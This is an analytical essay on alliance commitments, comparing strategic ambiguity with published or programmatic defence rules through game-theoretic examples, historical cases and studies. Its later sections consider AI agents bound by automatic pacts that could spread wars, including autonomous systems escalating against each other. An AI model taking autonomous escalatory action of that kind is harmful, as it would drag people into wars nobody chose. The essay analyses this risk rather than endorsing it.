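States have often chosen ambiguity. Benson counts 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to their members. In 74, the members promised to help unconditionally. In 139, they promised to help only if a state outside the alliance started the conflict. The other 46 were ambiguous because they did not automatically oblige any member to fight. Taiwan is therefore not the only case of ambiguity, but conditional promises were three times as common as ambiguous ones, even without machines to enforce the conditions.

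Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, tested whether the type of treaty affects how often an ally starts disputes. Their 188,326 observations covered pairs of states that were close neighbours or included a major power. Each observation recorded whether one state began a dispute with the other in a given year by using, displaying or threatening force. They separated "revisionist" states, which had publicly called for a change in the status quo, from the rest.

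The raw counts suggest strong moral hazard among revisionist states. Those with an unconditional promise of help began a dispute in 109 of 159 observations (69 percent), compared with 1,505 of 3,067 (49 percent) for those without one. Non-revisionist states with an unconditional promise began a dispute in only 21 of 10,294 observations.

The gap almost disappears in a statistical model that allows for other influences, such as distance, democracy and relative power. The model predicts these yearly chances that a state will begin a dispute:

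| Promise the state holds | Revisionist state | Other state |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 32.13% | 0.31% |
| Unconditional promise | 32.49% | 0.24% |
| Conditional promise | 32.23% | 0.18% |

In these predictions, an unconditional promise changed a revisionist state's chance of starting a dispute by less than half a percentage point, an effect Benson and colleagues call "dramatic". Whether a state was revisionist mattered far more than what its treaty said. Replacing an unconditional promise with a conditional one lowered a revisionist state's predicted chance of starting a dispute by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

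These results give little reason to hope that a well-drafted condition will restrain a bold ally. But a government can waive a condition in a treaty, and its ally knows this, so the results are not a fair test of a verifiable program. They also don't test ambiguity, because Benson and colleagues compared conditional and unconditional promises and had no separate category for ambiguous ones. In their full model, neither kind of promise had a statistically clear effect on whether other states started disputes with the state that received it.

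### When an emboldened ally deters

Ambiguity is valuable only if the defender wants a less bold ally. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay show when the defender should want a bolder one. In their model, a challenger can threaten a state, which then either gives in or fights. If the state gives in, it loses an amount x of what it holds. If it fights, the challenger wins with probability p, and the state bears a cost c, which only the state knows, but receives aid worth θ from its partner.

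The threatened state keeps 1 − x if it gives in and expects 1 − p − c + θ if it fights, so it fights when c is less than x − p + θ. More aid makes it willing to fight at a higher cost, which is the moral hazard in this model. The challenger gets 0 if it makes no threat, x if the state gives in, and p − k if the state fights, where k is the challenger's cost of war.

The effect of this boldness depends on whether the challenger would gain from a war. If p is less than k, the challenger would lose if war were certain, so any threat it makes is a gamble that the other state will give in. Enough aid makes resistance so likely that the gamble is no longer worthwhile. When p is less than k for both partners, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay prove that they always agree on an alliance that deters every threat, and neither has to send the aid. If p is greater than k for both, the challenger would gain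 even if war were certain. Aid then only encourages the partners to fight wars they should have avoided, and they do better without an alliance.

The model assumes that everyone believes the promise of aid, which is what a verifiable program is supposed to achieve. Against a challenger that can be deterred, the defender would want that promise to be firm, because ambiguity would reduce its effect. But the threatened state in this model can only respond to threats, so it can't provoke a war as the bold ally in the running example can.

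In practice, a clear promise may make an ally both resist harder and take more risks. *Ambiguity Is a Fact, Not a Policy* (Rovner 2021) cites a survey in Taiwan which found that a clear American promise would make people fight harder and also encourage them to support independence. Fighting harder would help deter China, but a move towards independence might hasten an attack. The case for ambiguity therefore applies mainly to allies that can start a war as well as resist an attack.

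### A machine can publish a lottery

Supporters of verifiable commitments can reply that the ambiguity in Benson's theory is a lottery with published odds, which a program could run without hiding anything.

Governments can only approximate such a lottery. Benson notes that many alliances leave the decision to an outside body whose verdict is unpredictable. The parties must guess the odds, and the body may favour one of them. A program using a shared random draw could give exact odds and would follow the result, whereas a government that had drawn "stay out" might still fight if it saw its ally losing.

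With a cautious ally, a lottery at q = 0.5 keeps the peace, and nobody has to determine who started a war. It works less well once a war has begun, for example after a clash between patrols escalates in a way nobody planned. The defender then has an even chance of abandoning an ally that did nothing wrong, or of fighting for one that was at fault. The lottery reduces entrapment and abandonment only by making war less likely to start.

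The lottery fails even at this when the ally is bold, because no single q both deters the challenger and restrains the ally. Restraining a bold ally without knowing who started the war requires a kind of uncertainty that a lottery doesn't provide.

### Ellsberg ambiguity and the bold ally

*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models a great power deciding whether to protect a smaller state from another great power, using the United States, Taiwan and China as its examples. American neutrality invites Chinese aggression, but a promise of protection may lead Taiwan to spend less on its own defence. The strategy that deters best is ambiguous in Ellsberg's sense, meaning that neither China nor Taiwan can attach a single probability to American help. China then acts as if help is certain, and Taiwan acts as if it will get none.

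Both reactions are natural for parties that prepare for their own worst case. The challenger's worst case is that the defender fights, while the ally's is that the defender stays out. *Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition* uses a standard worst-case rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. A player who can't settle on one probability distribution considers a set of them, finds each action's lowest expected payoff across the set, and chooses the action for which this lowest payoff is highest.

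The same rule can apply to provocation in the running example. The challenger judges an attack by the highest q it considers possible, and the bold ally judges a provocation by the lowest.

| What both parties believe about q | Challenger's worst-case gain from attacking | Bold ally's worst-case gain from provoking a war |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.25 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
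| Between 0.1 and 0.6 | −3 | −1 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | −7 | −2 |

Any range that includes both 0.2 and 0.3 holds both parties back. If they consider every value of q possible, their worst-case results are −7 and −2, the same as if the defender fought only after an unprovoked attack. Ellsberg ambiguity can therefore deter and restrain as well as a perfect conditional rule, and the defender doesn't need to find out who started the war. This is the best argument for keeping a commitment ambiguous when the ally is bold.

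American policy towards Taiwan resembles Ellsberg ambiguity more than a lottery, since Washington publishes no odds of intervening. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) says the policy is also meant to leave everyone unsure how far any intervention would go.

In an extension of the model in *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, ambiguity is an option only for a great power that is sufficiently stronger than its rival. As the two approach equality, the rival can offer the smaller state protection of its own. The defender then makes a firm promise and accepts weaker deterrence to keep the smaller state from changing sides. The paper uses this result to explain why the United States might be about to abandon ambiguity over Taiwan. Among AI agents of similar strength, a defender might have to make its promises clear for the same reason.

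### What inspection would do to it

Full inspection would destroy Ellsberg ambiguity. Suppose the bold ally and the challenger both think that q could be anything from 0 to 1, and then the defender lets them read its program. If they find that q is 0.9, the ally expects to gain 7 by provoking a war. If they find that q is 0.1, the challenger expects to gain 2 by attacking. Whatever number they find, at least one of them has a reason to act, so the defender would have been safer keeping the program private.

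Inspectors usually can't check a human government's intentions. Baliga and Sjöström study whether verified facts can promote peace, using a model in which weapons inspectors make no mistakes and cost very little. Even these inspectors verify only a state's military capability, and what the state wants remains "soft" information that nobody can check. A readable program could let inspectors check an agent's intentions as well, and Ellsberg ambiguity depends on those intentions staying uncertain.

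A defender could try to keep part of its program sealed, perhaps by binding itself to a secret threshold. Hiding the number may not be enough, though, because the other parties can consider which number the defender would have wanted to choose. If everyone knows that it would rather avoid a war, the high end of the range stops being believable and the challenger has less to fear. A defender known to be unable to do without its ally has trouble making the low end believable, which gives the ally less reason to hold back.

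Ambiguity also works only if the parties are pessimistic enough. Suppose each party considers every q possible, and gives weight w to its worst case and 1 − w to its best. The challenger then values an attack at 3 − 10w, so it holds back when w is at least 0.3. The bold ally values a provocation at 8 − 10w, so it holds back only when w is at least 0.8. Ambiguity that easily deters the challenger could therefore still fail to restrain the ally.

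An AI agent built to maximise its expected payoff might not be pessimistic. It would assign a single probability to the defender's help, however little it knew. If the challenger and the bold ally both put that probability at 0.5, the challenger would expect to lose 2 by attacking and would hold back, but the ally would expect to gain 3 by provoking a war. An agent that guarded against its worst case would stay at peace in the same position. A defender relying on ambiguity would therefore need to know how the other agents handle unknown probabilities. It might learn this by inspecting them, if it didn't have to let them inspect it in return.

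The debate over Taiwan gives only rough clues about whether governments plan for the worst case. ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs Clarity* sorts the arguments from 50 opinion pieces and academic articles. Some supporters of a clear promise claim that the Chinese military already expects American forces to intervene and prepares accordingly, as a pessimistic challenger should. But some supporters of ambiguity complain that Taiwan spends far too little on defence, which suggests it isn't planning to fight alone. If both claims are right, ambiguity has had more of the intended effect on China than on Taiwan.

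### When the other side reads ambiguity as weakness

A challenger or an ally may assume the best case instead of the worst. In the running example, if every q is possible, an optimistic challenger acts as if the defender will stay out and expects to gain 3. An optimistic bold ally acts as if help is certain and expects to gain 8. Ambiguity would therefore encourage both to act, though it would restrain them if they were pessimists.

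Critics have often blamed ambiguity for wars. Benson lists cases that scholars have cited, including Grey's refusal to commit himself in July 1914, the weak guarantees to Czechoslovakia and Poland before the Second World War, and the mixed signals that the United States sent before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Turpin similarly argues that China today has the forces and the motive to attack and might mistake American ambiguity for a lack of resolve. These cases show that ambiguity can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because historians look for the causes of wars that happened, and a challenger that ambiguity deterred may leave little evidence.

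A conditional promise to help Taiwan might restrain it as well as ambiguity does. ChinaTalk reports a survey by the political scientist Austin Horng-en Wang that compared ambiguity with a promise to help only if Taiwan did not seek formal independence. Both reduced Taiwanese citizens' support for independence by similar amounts. A survey of citizens can't show what a government would do in a crisis, but this result gives the defender no reason to prefer ambiguity for restraining its ally.

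Rovner objects that the United States can't really make its commitments clear. They have to survive changes of president, and nobody can know how future leaders in Beijing or Taipei will interpret them. A promise to resist "unprovoked aggression" also doesn't specify what counts as unprovoked or as aggression. It's unclear, for example, whether it would cover a Chinese attack on an unpopulated area, or one that disabled military networks without killing anyone. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* likewise concludes that a clearer policy would have to define its triggers, especially for a blockade and for pressure short of war.

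A program could make a defender's intentions less ambiguous, because an election would not change it and it could bind its owner's successors if they had no way to replace it. But people would still have to define provocation and attack before knowing the circumstances. An AI defender might therefore lose the sometimes useful ambiguity about its intentions without making clear exactly what its promise covers.

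### The Corcyra Dilemma

An attack can also change how much a commitment is worth to the defender. Adam Kuź, a political scientist writing for the Modern War Institute, calls this the Corcyra Dilemma. A great power makes a limited commitment to a weaker partner to deter attacks without accepting every risk. A rival sees the limits and tests them by attacking. The great power may then find that standing aside would do it much more harm than it had expected, because its other allies are watching.

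The name comes from a crisis before the Peloponnesian War. In 433 BCE the island state of Corcyra asked Athens for help against Corinth. The Athenians wanted to keep Corcyra's large fleet out of Corinthian hands without breaking the existing peace, so they rejected a full alliance and agreed to a defensive one. They first sent only ten ships, with orders that restricted when they could fight. At the battle of Sybota, the Athenians found it difficult to keep this limited support separate from direct involvement. Kuź doesn't claim that Corcyra made the wider war inevitable, and says that many ambiguous commitments never produce the dilemma.

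Suppose everyone in the running example puts q at 0.2 before a crisis. The bold ally has nothing to gain from provoking a war, but the challenger expects to gain 1 by attacking, so it attacks. The attack makes standing aside less attractive, so q rises to 0.7. The challenger now expects to lose 4 from the war, and would not have attacked if it had foreseen the change. But foresight doesn't solve the problem. If q also rises to 0.7 in a war that the ally provokes, an ally that foresees this expects to gain 5 by provoking one.

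Limited commitments can survive a test, as in Kuź's example of the 1958 crisis over Quemoy and the neighbouring Matsu islands. Eisenhower saw little strategic value in the islands but recognised that earlier American decisions had made them politically difficult to give up. The United States left the exact extent of its commitment uncertain while its forces helped resupply the islands, and it avoided a wider war. Kuź concludes that ambiguity is safer when the challenger can see that the defender has the forces to resist.

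A program that ran a fixed lottery would avoid the Corcyra Dilemma, because an attack wouldn't change its odds. A defender at q = 0.2 would still be at 0.2 after the first shots, and the challenger would know this in advance. But the defender couldn't change those odds if the attack showed that its ally mattered more than it had thought. Kuź wants governments to keep ways out of a crisis after it begins, and a binding program would remove some of them.

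## The case that a published threshold will be exploited

A program with fixed odds would spare the defender the Corcyra Dilemma, but it would also show the challenger how much it can take without a war. Even if everyone reads the trigger correctly and the defender always does what its program requires, the rule may still fail, because parties who know the exact threshold can adjust their behaviour to it.

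### Many small gains

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, compares the challenger to a child whose parents forbid it to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long the parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight. A state can do the same by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. It calls the incident an accident if it meets resistance, and otherwise treats the intrusion as a precedent and goes further next time.

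This is usually called salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) describes it as a series of limited faits accomplis, gains that a state takes, leaving others to decide whether to reverse them. The tactic is more attractive when retaliation would be costly and reversal is unlikely. According to the paper, the term dates back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of getting his rivals to cut away their own party "like slices of salami".

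Schelling observed that every commitment has some threshold below which nobody acts on it, and that the threshold is usually unclear. A challenger therefore has to probe for it and may misjudge it. If the threshold is published, the challenger can read it in advance.

Suppose the defender fights if any single act takes 2 or more units from the protected ally. A challenger that attacks as in the running example, to take 3 units at once, sets off the trigger and ends with −7. A challenger that takes 1 unit on ten occasions never sets it off and ends with 10. The ally loses more than three times as much as it would have lost in the attack that the rule prevents, and the program has worked exactly as written. (The example assumes that the ally can't stop the small gains by itself.)

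Lowering the threshold forces a challenger to encroach in smaller steps, but a threshold low enough to catch every step also catches trivial incidents. Schelling doubted that any country would start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wandered across its border. He also pointed out that a threat has to come with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other side believes that stopping will keep it safe. An effective threat must therefore leave some actions below the threshold unpunished, and the challenger exploits that.

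### How states take territory now

The political scientist Dan Altman has studied how often states make such gains. His book *Taking Territory* uses data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the publisher's description on the bookseller Sanctum Books' site. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) reports his finding that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 but small seizures have continued. He also finds that states attempting conquest before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, while today they more often seize a small region and then try to avoid a war. Altman had earlier found that states gained territory more successfully by military fait accompli than by coercion, according to War on the Rocks.

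*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger trying to make gains on its own and an adversary trying to counter them. In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman warned that a state able to deter a full-scale attack may still fail to deter a fait accompli, and that a clear declaratory policy is "no panacea". He often preferred trip-wires, such as the Western garrison in Cold War Berlin. A challenger can't take ground that a garrison holds without confronting its soldiers, so even a small gain becomes a serious violation. But deploying a trip-wire can provoke the other side.

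Altman's findings show that small seizures are common and can succeed, but not that precise commitments encourage them. A state may choose a small target because it is easy to take, whatever anyone has promised. A fait accompli also need not be part of a series of small gains. War on the Rocks cites Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which was neither gradual nor coercive.

### Did Acheson's perimeter invite a war?

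Dean Acheson's speech to the National Press Club on 12 January 1950 is the best-known case of a published line that supposedly invited an attack. Acheson, the American secretary of state, described a "defensive perimeter" that ran through the Aleutian Islands, Japan, the Ryukyu Islands and the Philippines, which left out South Korea and Taiwan. North Korea invaded South Korea that June, and within days Senator Robert Taft blamed Acheson. Eisenhower repeated the charge in his 1952 presidential campaign.

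The speech was less clear than its critics suggested. CFR's *Did Dean Acheson Unintentionally Encourage the Start of the Korean War?* (2026) recounts that Acheson said people attacked outside the perimeter should first resist on their own, then rely on the commitments of the world under the United Nations Charter. He later pointed out Australia and New Zealand had also been outside the perimeter, and nobody had attacked them.

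For about thirty years, most historians agreed that the United States had given North Korea a "green light" to attack South Korea, though many thought Secretary of State Dean Acheson's January 1950 speech was only one part of the policy that gave it. Matray (2002), in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*, concludes from Soviet documents that the speech had "little if any impact". Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, worried about American intervention until the war began. Five days after the speech, the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung pleaded for permission to attack but didn't mention it. Matray says Kim thought Acheson had placed South Korea inside the American defensive perimeter. He found only one released Soviet document in which Communist leaders discussed the speech, and they were talking about China.

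Other historians disagree. Sergei Goncharov, John Lewis and Xue Litai relied on an interview with a former Soviet official, who said that Stalin studied Acheson's speech carefully and that it influenced him significantly. A historian interviewed by American RadioWorks thinks Stalin changed his mind in early January 1950, probably because he had learned of NSC 48, the secret American policy paper behind the speech. Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that when Stalin explained his decision to Kim that April, the first reason he gave was the Communist victory in China. CFR says historians still debate the speech's effect, and lists other signs of weak American commitment. American troops had begun leaving South Korea in June 1949, for example, and the House of Representatives rejected an aid bill for the country nine days after Acheson spoke.

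The speech is therefore weak evidence that publishing a line causes an attack. If Stalin acted on NSC 48, the danger came from his knowledge of the line, and a published program would give every challenger that knowledge. But the United States fought for South Korea anyway. A program limited to defending Acheson's perimeter, with no provision for the United Nations, would have kept the United States out of the war, and an attacker relying on it would have correctly expected no American intervention.

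### Provocations that the rule does not list

The protected ally can exploit a published rule too. Matray's documents include an example, with Stalin as the defender and Kim as the ally. In early 1949 Stalin refused Kim an alliance treaty, partly, in Matray's view, to avoid having to defend North Korea in a war Kim had started. That March he told Kim to keep the border peaceful and wait for South Korea to attack, because a northern offensive would then look like a counterattack.

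Kim spent the following months looking for ways around this condition. He warned that South Korea was about to attack and proposed a limited operation to seize the Ongjin peninsula first. The Soviet embassy reported that there had been no serious incidents on the border for weeks, and Moscow refused. In October Stalin reprimanded his ambassador for failing to report border clashes that the North Koreans had started. By January 1950 Kim was complaining that South Korea had not given him a pretext and threatening to ask China for help instead. The condition delayed a general invasion but did not stop Kim from provoking South Korea on a smaller scale.

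A bold ally could do something similar under PACT. Suppose the program counts a declaration of independence and a cross-border attack as provocations, and the ally instead arms rebels inside the challenger's territory. If the challenger responds by invading, ORIGIN becomes "challenger attacked", the defender fights with certainty, and the ally gets the 8 it would have got from a blank cheque. The program has read every listed event correctly, but its list doesn't include everything the defender would regard as provocation.

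*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites the view that courts often prefer somewhat vague standards to specific rules because standards are harder to game, an argument legal scholars have made about taxes and contracts. A defence pact could likewise withdraw help after "any serious provocation", which would give the ally a reason to avoid borderline cases. But someone would have to judge each case, and the ally could predict the defender's response only as well as it could predict the judge's decision.

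### When hidden rules work better

Economists have studied when hiding part of a rule reduces gaming. Ederer and colleagues cite American law schools that admitted fewer full-time students to raise the median test scores counted in a published ranking. In their model, an employer wants effort on two tasks, but only the worker knows which one is easier. If the employer announces a fixed rate of pay for each task, the worker puts too much effort into the easier one. Even a menu of such schemes can't get both types of worker, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to put effort into both tasks.

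The employer can instead announce two pay schedules, each favouring a different task, and choose between them by a fair coin toss whose result the worker doesn't know while working. A worker who dislikes risk will then hedge by dividing the effort more evenly. Ederer and colleagues prove that this can beat every transparent scheme of the kind they consider, for example when the worker only slightly prefers one task. But some transparent scheme does better if the worker has no private information or isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer has too little need for balanced effort. The employer also has to pay the worker more to accept the risk.

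A challenger may likewise know better than the defender whether seizing an islet or cutting a cable would be easier. If a published rule punishes seizures more heavily, the challenger can cut cables instead. The defender could publish two rules, one harsher on seizures and the other harsher on cable cutting, and toss a coin after the act to decide which applies. This kind of opacity is a published lottery. A challenger that cared only about averages would have no reason to hedge against it and would choose whichever act had the better average result.

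Announcing exactly what will happen sometimes works better than leaving it vague. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares school tests with the policing of speeding. For students who find learning hard, the best policy is to announce exactly what the test will cover, because a weak incentive spread over the whole subject may not get them to study at all. A vaguer standard works better for more able students.

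The same logic applies to deterrence when resources are limited. Suppose police can check 50 of 100 people, and half of the 100 will offend unless they are certain to be caught. Random checks deter nobody, but if the police announce that they will check everyone in one arbitrary half, they deter the 25 or so likely offenders in that half. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that random "crackdowns", or intermittent heavy surveillance, can be part of an optimal policing strategy, and find support for their theory in Belgian traffic data. A defender with few forces who faces a determined challenger might do better to guarantee help to a few places than to offer every place a small chance of it.

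### What adversaries do to public code

Blockchains offer some evidence about precise commitments when a lot of money is at stake. A blockchain is a record shared by many computers, and it can run programs that carry out agreements automatically. The block producer, who assembles the next block of the record, decides the sequence in which pending orders take effect. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how block producers simulate traders' pending orders and insert their own just before or after them to make a profit. For instance, if a program will buy an asset at any price up to 105 and the market price is 100, a block producer can buy first and sell to the program at nearly 105. The program runs as written, but the trader pays more than necessary.

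Sun and colleagues also mention a $20 million loss caused by people exploiting unequal payoffs in commitments. They use it to warn against relying on systems that watch for cheating and penalise it afterwards, when cheating that rarely succeeds can still earn an enormous amount. Penalties in a defence pact would likewise have to exceed the largest possible gain from exploiting the rule.

This is good evidence that adversaries will search public code for profitable gaps, but it is less useful for judging how many they would exploit in a war. A trader may lose little from a failed attempt, while a challenger that misjudges the defender in the running example loses 7. But the challenger could test thousands of plans against a copy of the defender's program and carry out only one that stayed below the trigger. The defender could run the same search before publishing its program and close the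 gaps it found.

### Adding up losses and scaling the response

The defender can counter salami tactics most directly by counting the ally's total losses instead of the size of each act. If the defender fights once the total reaches 2, the challenger in the earlier example can take 1 unit but not a second. Publishing the limit helps the defender. Schelling thought the Soviet Union kept adding to its presence in Cuba apparently without realising that American tolerance was finite, and a published total would have made the limit clear.

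If the running total of losses resets every year, the challenger can take 1 unit a year and have 10 after a decade without triggering the commitment. If it never resets, a long series of minor incidents can bring the total to 1.9, and an incident worth 0.1 then obliges the defender to go to war. A bold ally that expects to gain 8 from a war with help would only have to tempt the challenger into that last small incident, so a rule meant to prevent abandonment would make entrapment easier. The program also needs published rates for adding unlike losses, such as a fishing ground and a radar station, and the challenger can take whatever the rates undervalue.

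Alternatively, the response could rise with the size of the violation. If the defender imposes a penalty of 1.5 for each unit taken, the challenger loses 0.5 on every unit, whether it takes one or ten. Even small violations then leave the challenger worse off, and a minor incident doesn't start a war. Schelling describes a milder penalty like this. In 1945 French forces occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Harry Truman cut off supplies to the French army until it withdrew. The French depended on American supplies, so the pressure worked without any fighting.

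Few defenders have such a convenient penalty, and most penalties also hurt the side that imposes them. Recovering territory is harder than deterring its seizure, because the defender has to keep up the pressure until the challenger leaves. Schelling called this compellence. It requires a deadline and a believable assurance that the defender won't demand more afterwards. A verifiable program could supply both by specifying when the penalty will begin and ending it automatically when the challenger withdraws.

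### Random and secret thresholds

Schelling suggested that a defender without reliable trip-wires might get some of the same effect from an occasional booby trap placed at random. A program could do this by publishing a chance s that the defender fights over each slice of 1 unit. The challenger gains 1 if the defender doesn't fight and loses 7 if it does, so it expects (1 − s) − 7s, or 1 − 8s, from each slice. This is zero or less when s is at least 0.125, so a one-in-eight chance of war is enough to stop the challenger from taking the first slice.

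If s is set slightly too low, at 0.1, the challenger expects to gain 0.2 from each slice and keeps going, and the chance of war over ten slices is about 65 percent. Even a well-chosen s can't deter accidents. At s = 0.125, eight unintended intrusions the size of a slice would bring roughly a two-in-three chance of war.

The defender could instead fix the threshold in advance and keep it secret, while proving that it lies within a stated range. Sun and colleagues list commitment schemes and zero-knowledge proofs among the cryptographic tools that can help agents make credible commitments. A commitment scheme works like a sealed envelope, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a secret limit on the ally's total losses, the steps could be these:

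1. The defender chooses a whole number T from 1 to 4 and a long random number r.
2. It publishes C = gᵀ × hʳ, where g and h are public elements of a large mathematical group. The random r hides T. The defender can't later claim a different T as long as nobody can work out which power of g equals h.
3. It writes T as 1 + a + 2b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. It seals a and b in the same way and proves that each sealed number is 0 or 1, without revealing which. Anyone can check that the sealed numbers combine to give C, so T must lie between 1 and 4.
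4. After each loss, the program compares the total with T. If the total is lower, the program proves this and the defender stays out. Otherwise the defender fights and reveals T and r, which anyone can check against C.

Suppose the challenger thinks all four values are equally likely. Taking the first unit carries a one-in-four chance of war and an expected loss of 1. If no war follows, the chance rises to one in three for the second unit and one in two for the third, and taking the fourth makes war certain. At every step, the challenger has a reason to stop. Secrecy would be much less useful for a limit on each separate act, because the challenger would learn from one unpunished gain of 1 unit that gains of that size were always safe.

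The range also has to be narrow. If T could be anything from 1 to 16 with equal probability, taking the first unit would carry only a one-in-sixteen chance of war and an expected gain of 0.5. The challenger would do best to keep going until it had taken eight units, with an even chance of war along the way.

This method restores uncertainty about where in the range the line lies. If the defender chooses T by its own judgement, the uncertainty can be Ellsberg ambiguity, in which the challenger doesn't know even the odds. But a challenger convinced that the defender wants to avoid war may bet on T = 4 and take 3 units. The defender can prevent such guesses by drawing T at random with the two-number method of Kalai and colleagues, keeping its own number sealed while the other party's is public. Only the defender then knows T, but the challenger knows the odds of each value.

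Even if the threshold T is sealed, the challenger knows that it can inflict losses below the bottom of the range, or of kinds that the public rule doesn't count, without triggering the commitment. Each time the challenger tests the threshold, it also narrows the range, whether or not the defender fights. And if the challenger steals T from the defender's computers, it can again take everything short of T while the defender still believes that T is secret.

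## The case that automatic commitments spread wars

Secret thresholds and scaled penalties protect against a challenger that deliberately encroaches. But automatic commitments could also produce a large war that nobody chose, because one agent's defensive action may trigger another agent's commitment to fight.

Existing AI could enter decisions to go to war by advising human leaders or through automated self-defence, according to *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026). In the second case, autonomous aircraft or submarines from two states might escalate as they react to each other, or a program might answer a cyberattack with force. In an alliance of programs, such a response could also bring in states that had no part in the original clash.

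### How one defence rule sets off another

Suppose six agents form two blocs, with A1, A2 and A3 on one side and B1, B2 and B3 on the other. Each agent has a program that defends the other two in its bloc. If A1 strikes B1, what happens next depends on how the programs define an ally's enemy.

Under a broad rule, "fight whoever is at war with my ally", B2 and B3 fight A1 after it attacks B1. A2 and A3 fight B1 because it is at war with A1, and they are soon at war with B2 and B3 too. All six agents end up fighting although only A1 chose to attack, so A2 and A3 have been entrapped.

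Under a narrow rule, each agent fights whoever struck its ally first, and lawful defence does not count as a first strike. B2 and B3 again fight A1. But A1 struck first, and everyone who has hit it since was defending B1, so A2 and A3 stay out and the war stops at four agents.

B2 strikes A1 even though A1 never struck B2, so a simple record of who hit whom would list B2 as the first to strike in that pair. Without the clause about lawful defence, A2 and A3 would have to fight B2, and the war would again include everyone.

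| Rule that all six agents follow | What A2 and A3 do after A1 strikes B1 | Agents at war |
|---|---|---|
| Fight whoever is at war with my ally | Fight B1, then B2 and B3 | 6 |
| Fight whoever struck my ally first, with no exception for defence | Fight B2 and B3 | 6 |
| Fight whoever struck my ally first, with an exception for lawful defence | Stay out | 4 |
| The same rule, but the blocs disagree about who struck first | Fight B1, then B2 and B3 | 6 |

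The narrow rule applies PACT's main idea to two blocs, since it helps victims but not provokers. The rule also depends on a shared record. If A2 and A3 record B1 as the first to strike, they attack B1, and B2 and B3 treat this as a new first strike. All six agents then fight, even though every program is correct according to its own record.

### Chain-ganging and 1914

Political scientists call the human version of this process chain-ganging. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Jack Snyder, 1990; not the Glenn Snyder who described the alliance dilemma) took the idea from Kenneth Waltz's theory of international politics. Among several powers of similar strength, each depends on its allies for its safety. A state can't restrain a reckless ally by threatening to stay out of its war, because the ally's defeat would leave the state badly exposed. Waltz's example was 1914, when Germany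 had to follow Austria-Hungary into war or face its enemies alone, and Russia and France depended on each other in much the same way.

The opposite error is buck-passing, in which each state leaves others to stop a common enemy. Christensen and Snyder argue that European powers chain-ganged before the First World War because their leaders expected attacks to succeed quickly, so an ally might collapse unless help came at once. They passed the buck before the Second because leaders remembered the trenches, expected attacks to fail and thought they could wait. Both expectations were almost exactly wrong. If AI agents came to expect that a first strike could win within minutes, the same reasoning would push them towards pacts with few conditions and no delay.

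Germany's war plan of 1914, the Schlieffen Plan, also shows that a response can spread a war even if its trigger is narrow. It called for a rapid victory over France before a campaign against Russia, so a war that began in eastern Europe would immediately spread west. Parties to a verifiable pact would need to examine what its programs do after the trigger, including whose territory their forces would cross.

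Scholars dispute whether alliances dragged unwilling states into war in 1914. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) draws on research into how allies restrain each other to argue that the logic of chain-ganging theory is flawed and that the First World War is not an example of it. If that is right, the governments of 1914 had more freedom to refuse than Waltz thought. That would make 1914 weaker evidence that human alliances spread wars, but it does little to reduce the concern about automatic ones, which would remove that freedom.

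In November 1912 Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army to deter Serbia from taking too much territory after a war against Turkey. According to Christensen and Snyder, French leaders seemed keener on Russian military measures than the Russians were. Russia took only a few precautions. Its leaders believed that Germany was restraining Austria-Hungary, and an emergency review had found that Russian supplies were too low for a war. A program that answered mobilisation with mobilisation would have acted without regard to either consideration unless someone had thought to include them.

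In the two-bloc example, suppose governments decide afresh whether to honour the broad rule, and each of the four allies has an independent 50 percent chance of joining. The chance that all four join is then about 6 percent, while with programs it is certain. Real governments watch one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, and once two had joined the others might feel they had to follow. Letting governments decide also leaves B1, in this example, with a 25 percent chance of fighting alone, which is the risk of abandonment that automatic rules are supposed to remove.

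### Forty-five pacts

More pacts also mean more places where a war can start by mistake. Suppose ten agents have a pact between every pair, which makes 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pacts. Each pact has a 1 percent chance per year of a false start, in which a program wrongly concludes that its ally is under attack and begins fighting. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false start in a year is

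1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 0.36.

If each pact has a 1 percent chance of a false start each year, a rate that sounds tolerable for one pact, then ten agents with 45 pacts have a 36 percent chance of at least one false start each year and about a 99 percent chance over a decade. With twenty agents and 190 pacts, the yearly chance would be about 85 percent. To keep the yearly chance at 1 percent for ten agents, each pact could have a false start only about once in 4,500 years.

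The calculation makes the strong assumption that the pacts' errors are independent. If all the pacts relied on the same faulty sensor, their errors would tend to occur together, so fewer years would have a false start but more pacts would misfire at once. The calculation also counts false starts rather than general wars, and how far each false start spreads depends on the rules.

If every pair of agents has a pact and one agent mistakenly attacks another, the remaining eight are allied to both. The broad rule obliges them to fight both sides. The narrow rule obliges them to fight the agent whose program made the error, so a single mistake puts nine agents at war with one. That agent would want a way to show that its attack was an accident and to stop it before the others responded.

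### What happens at machine speed

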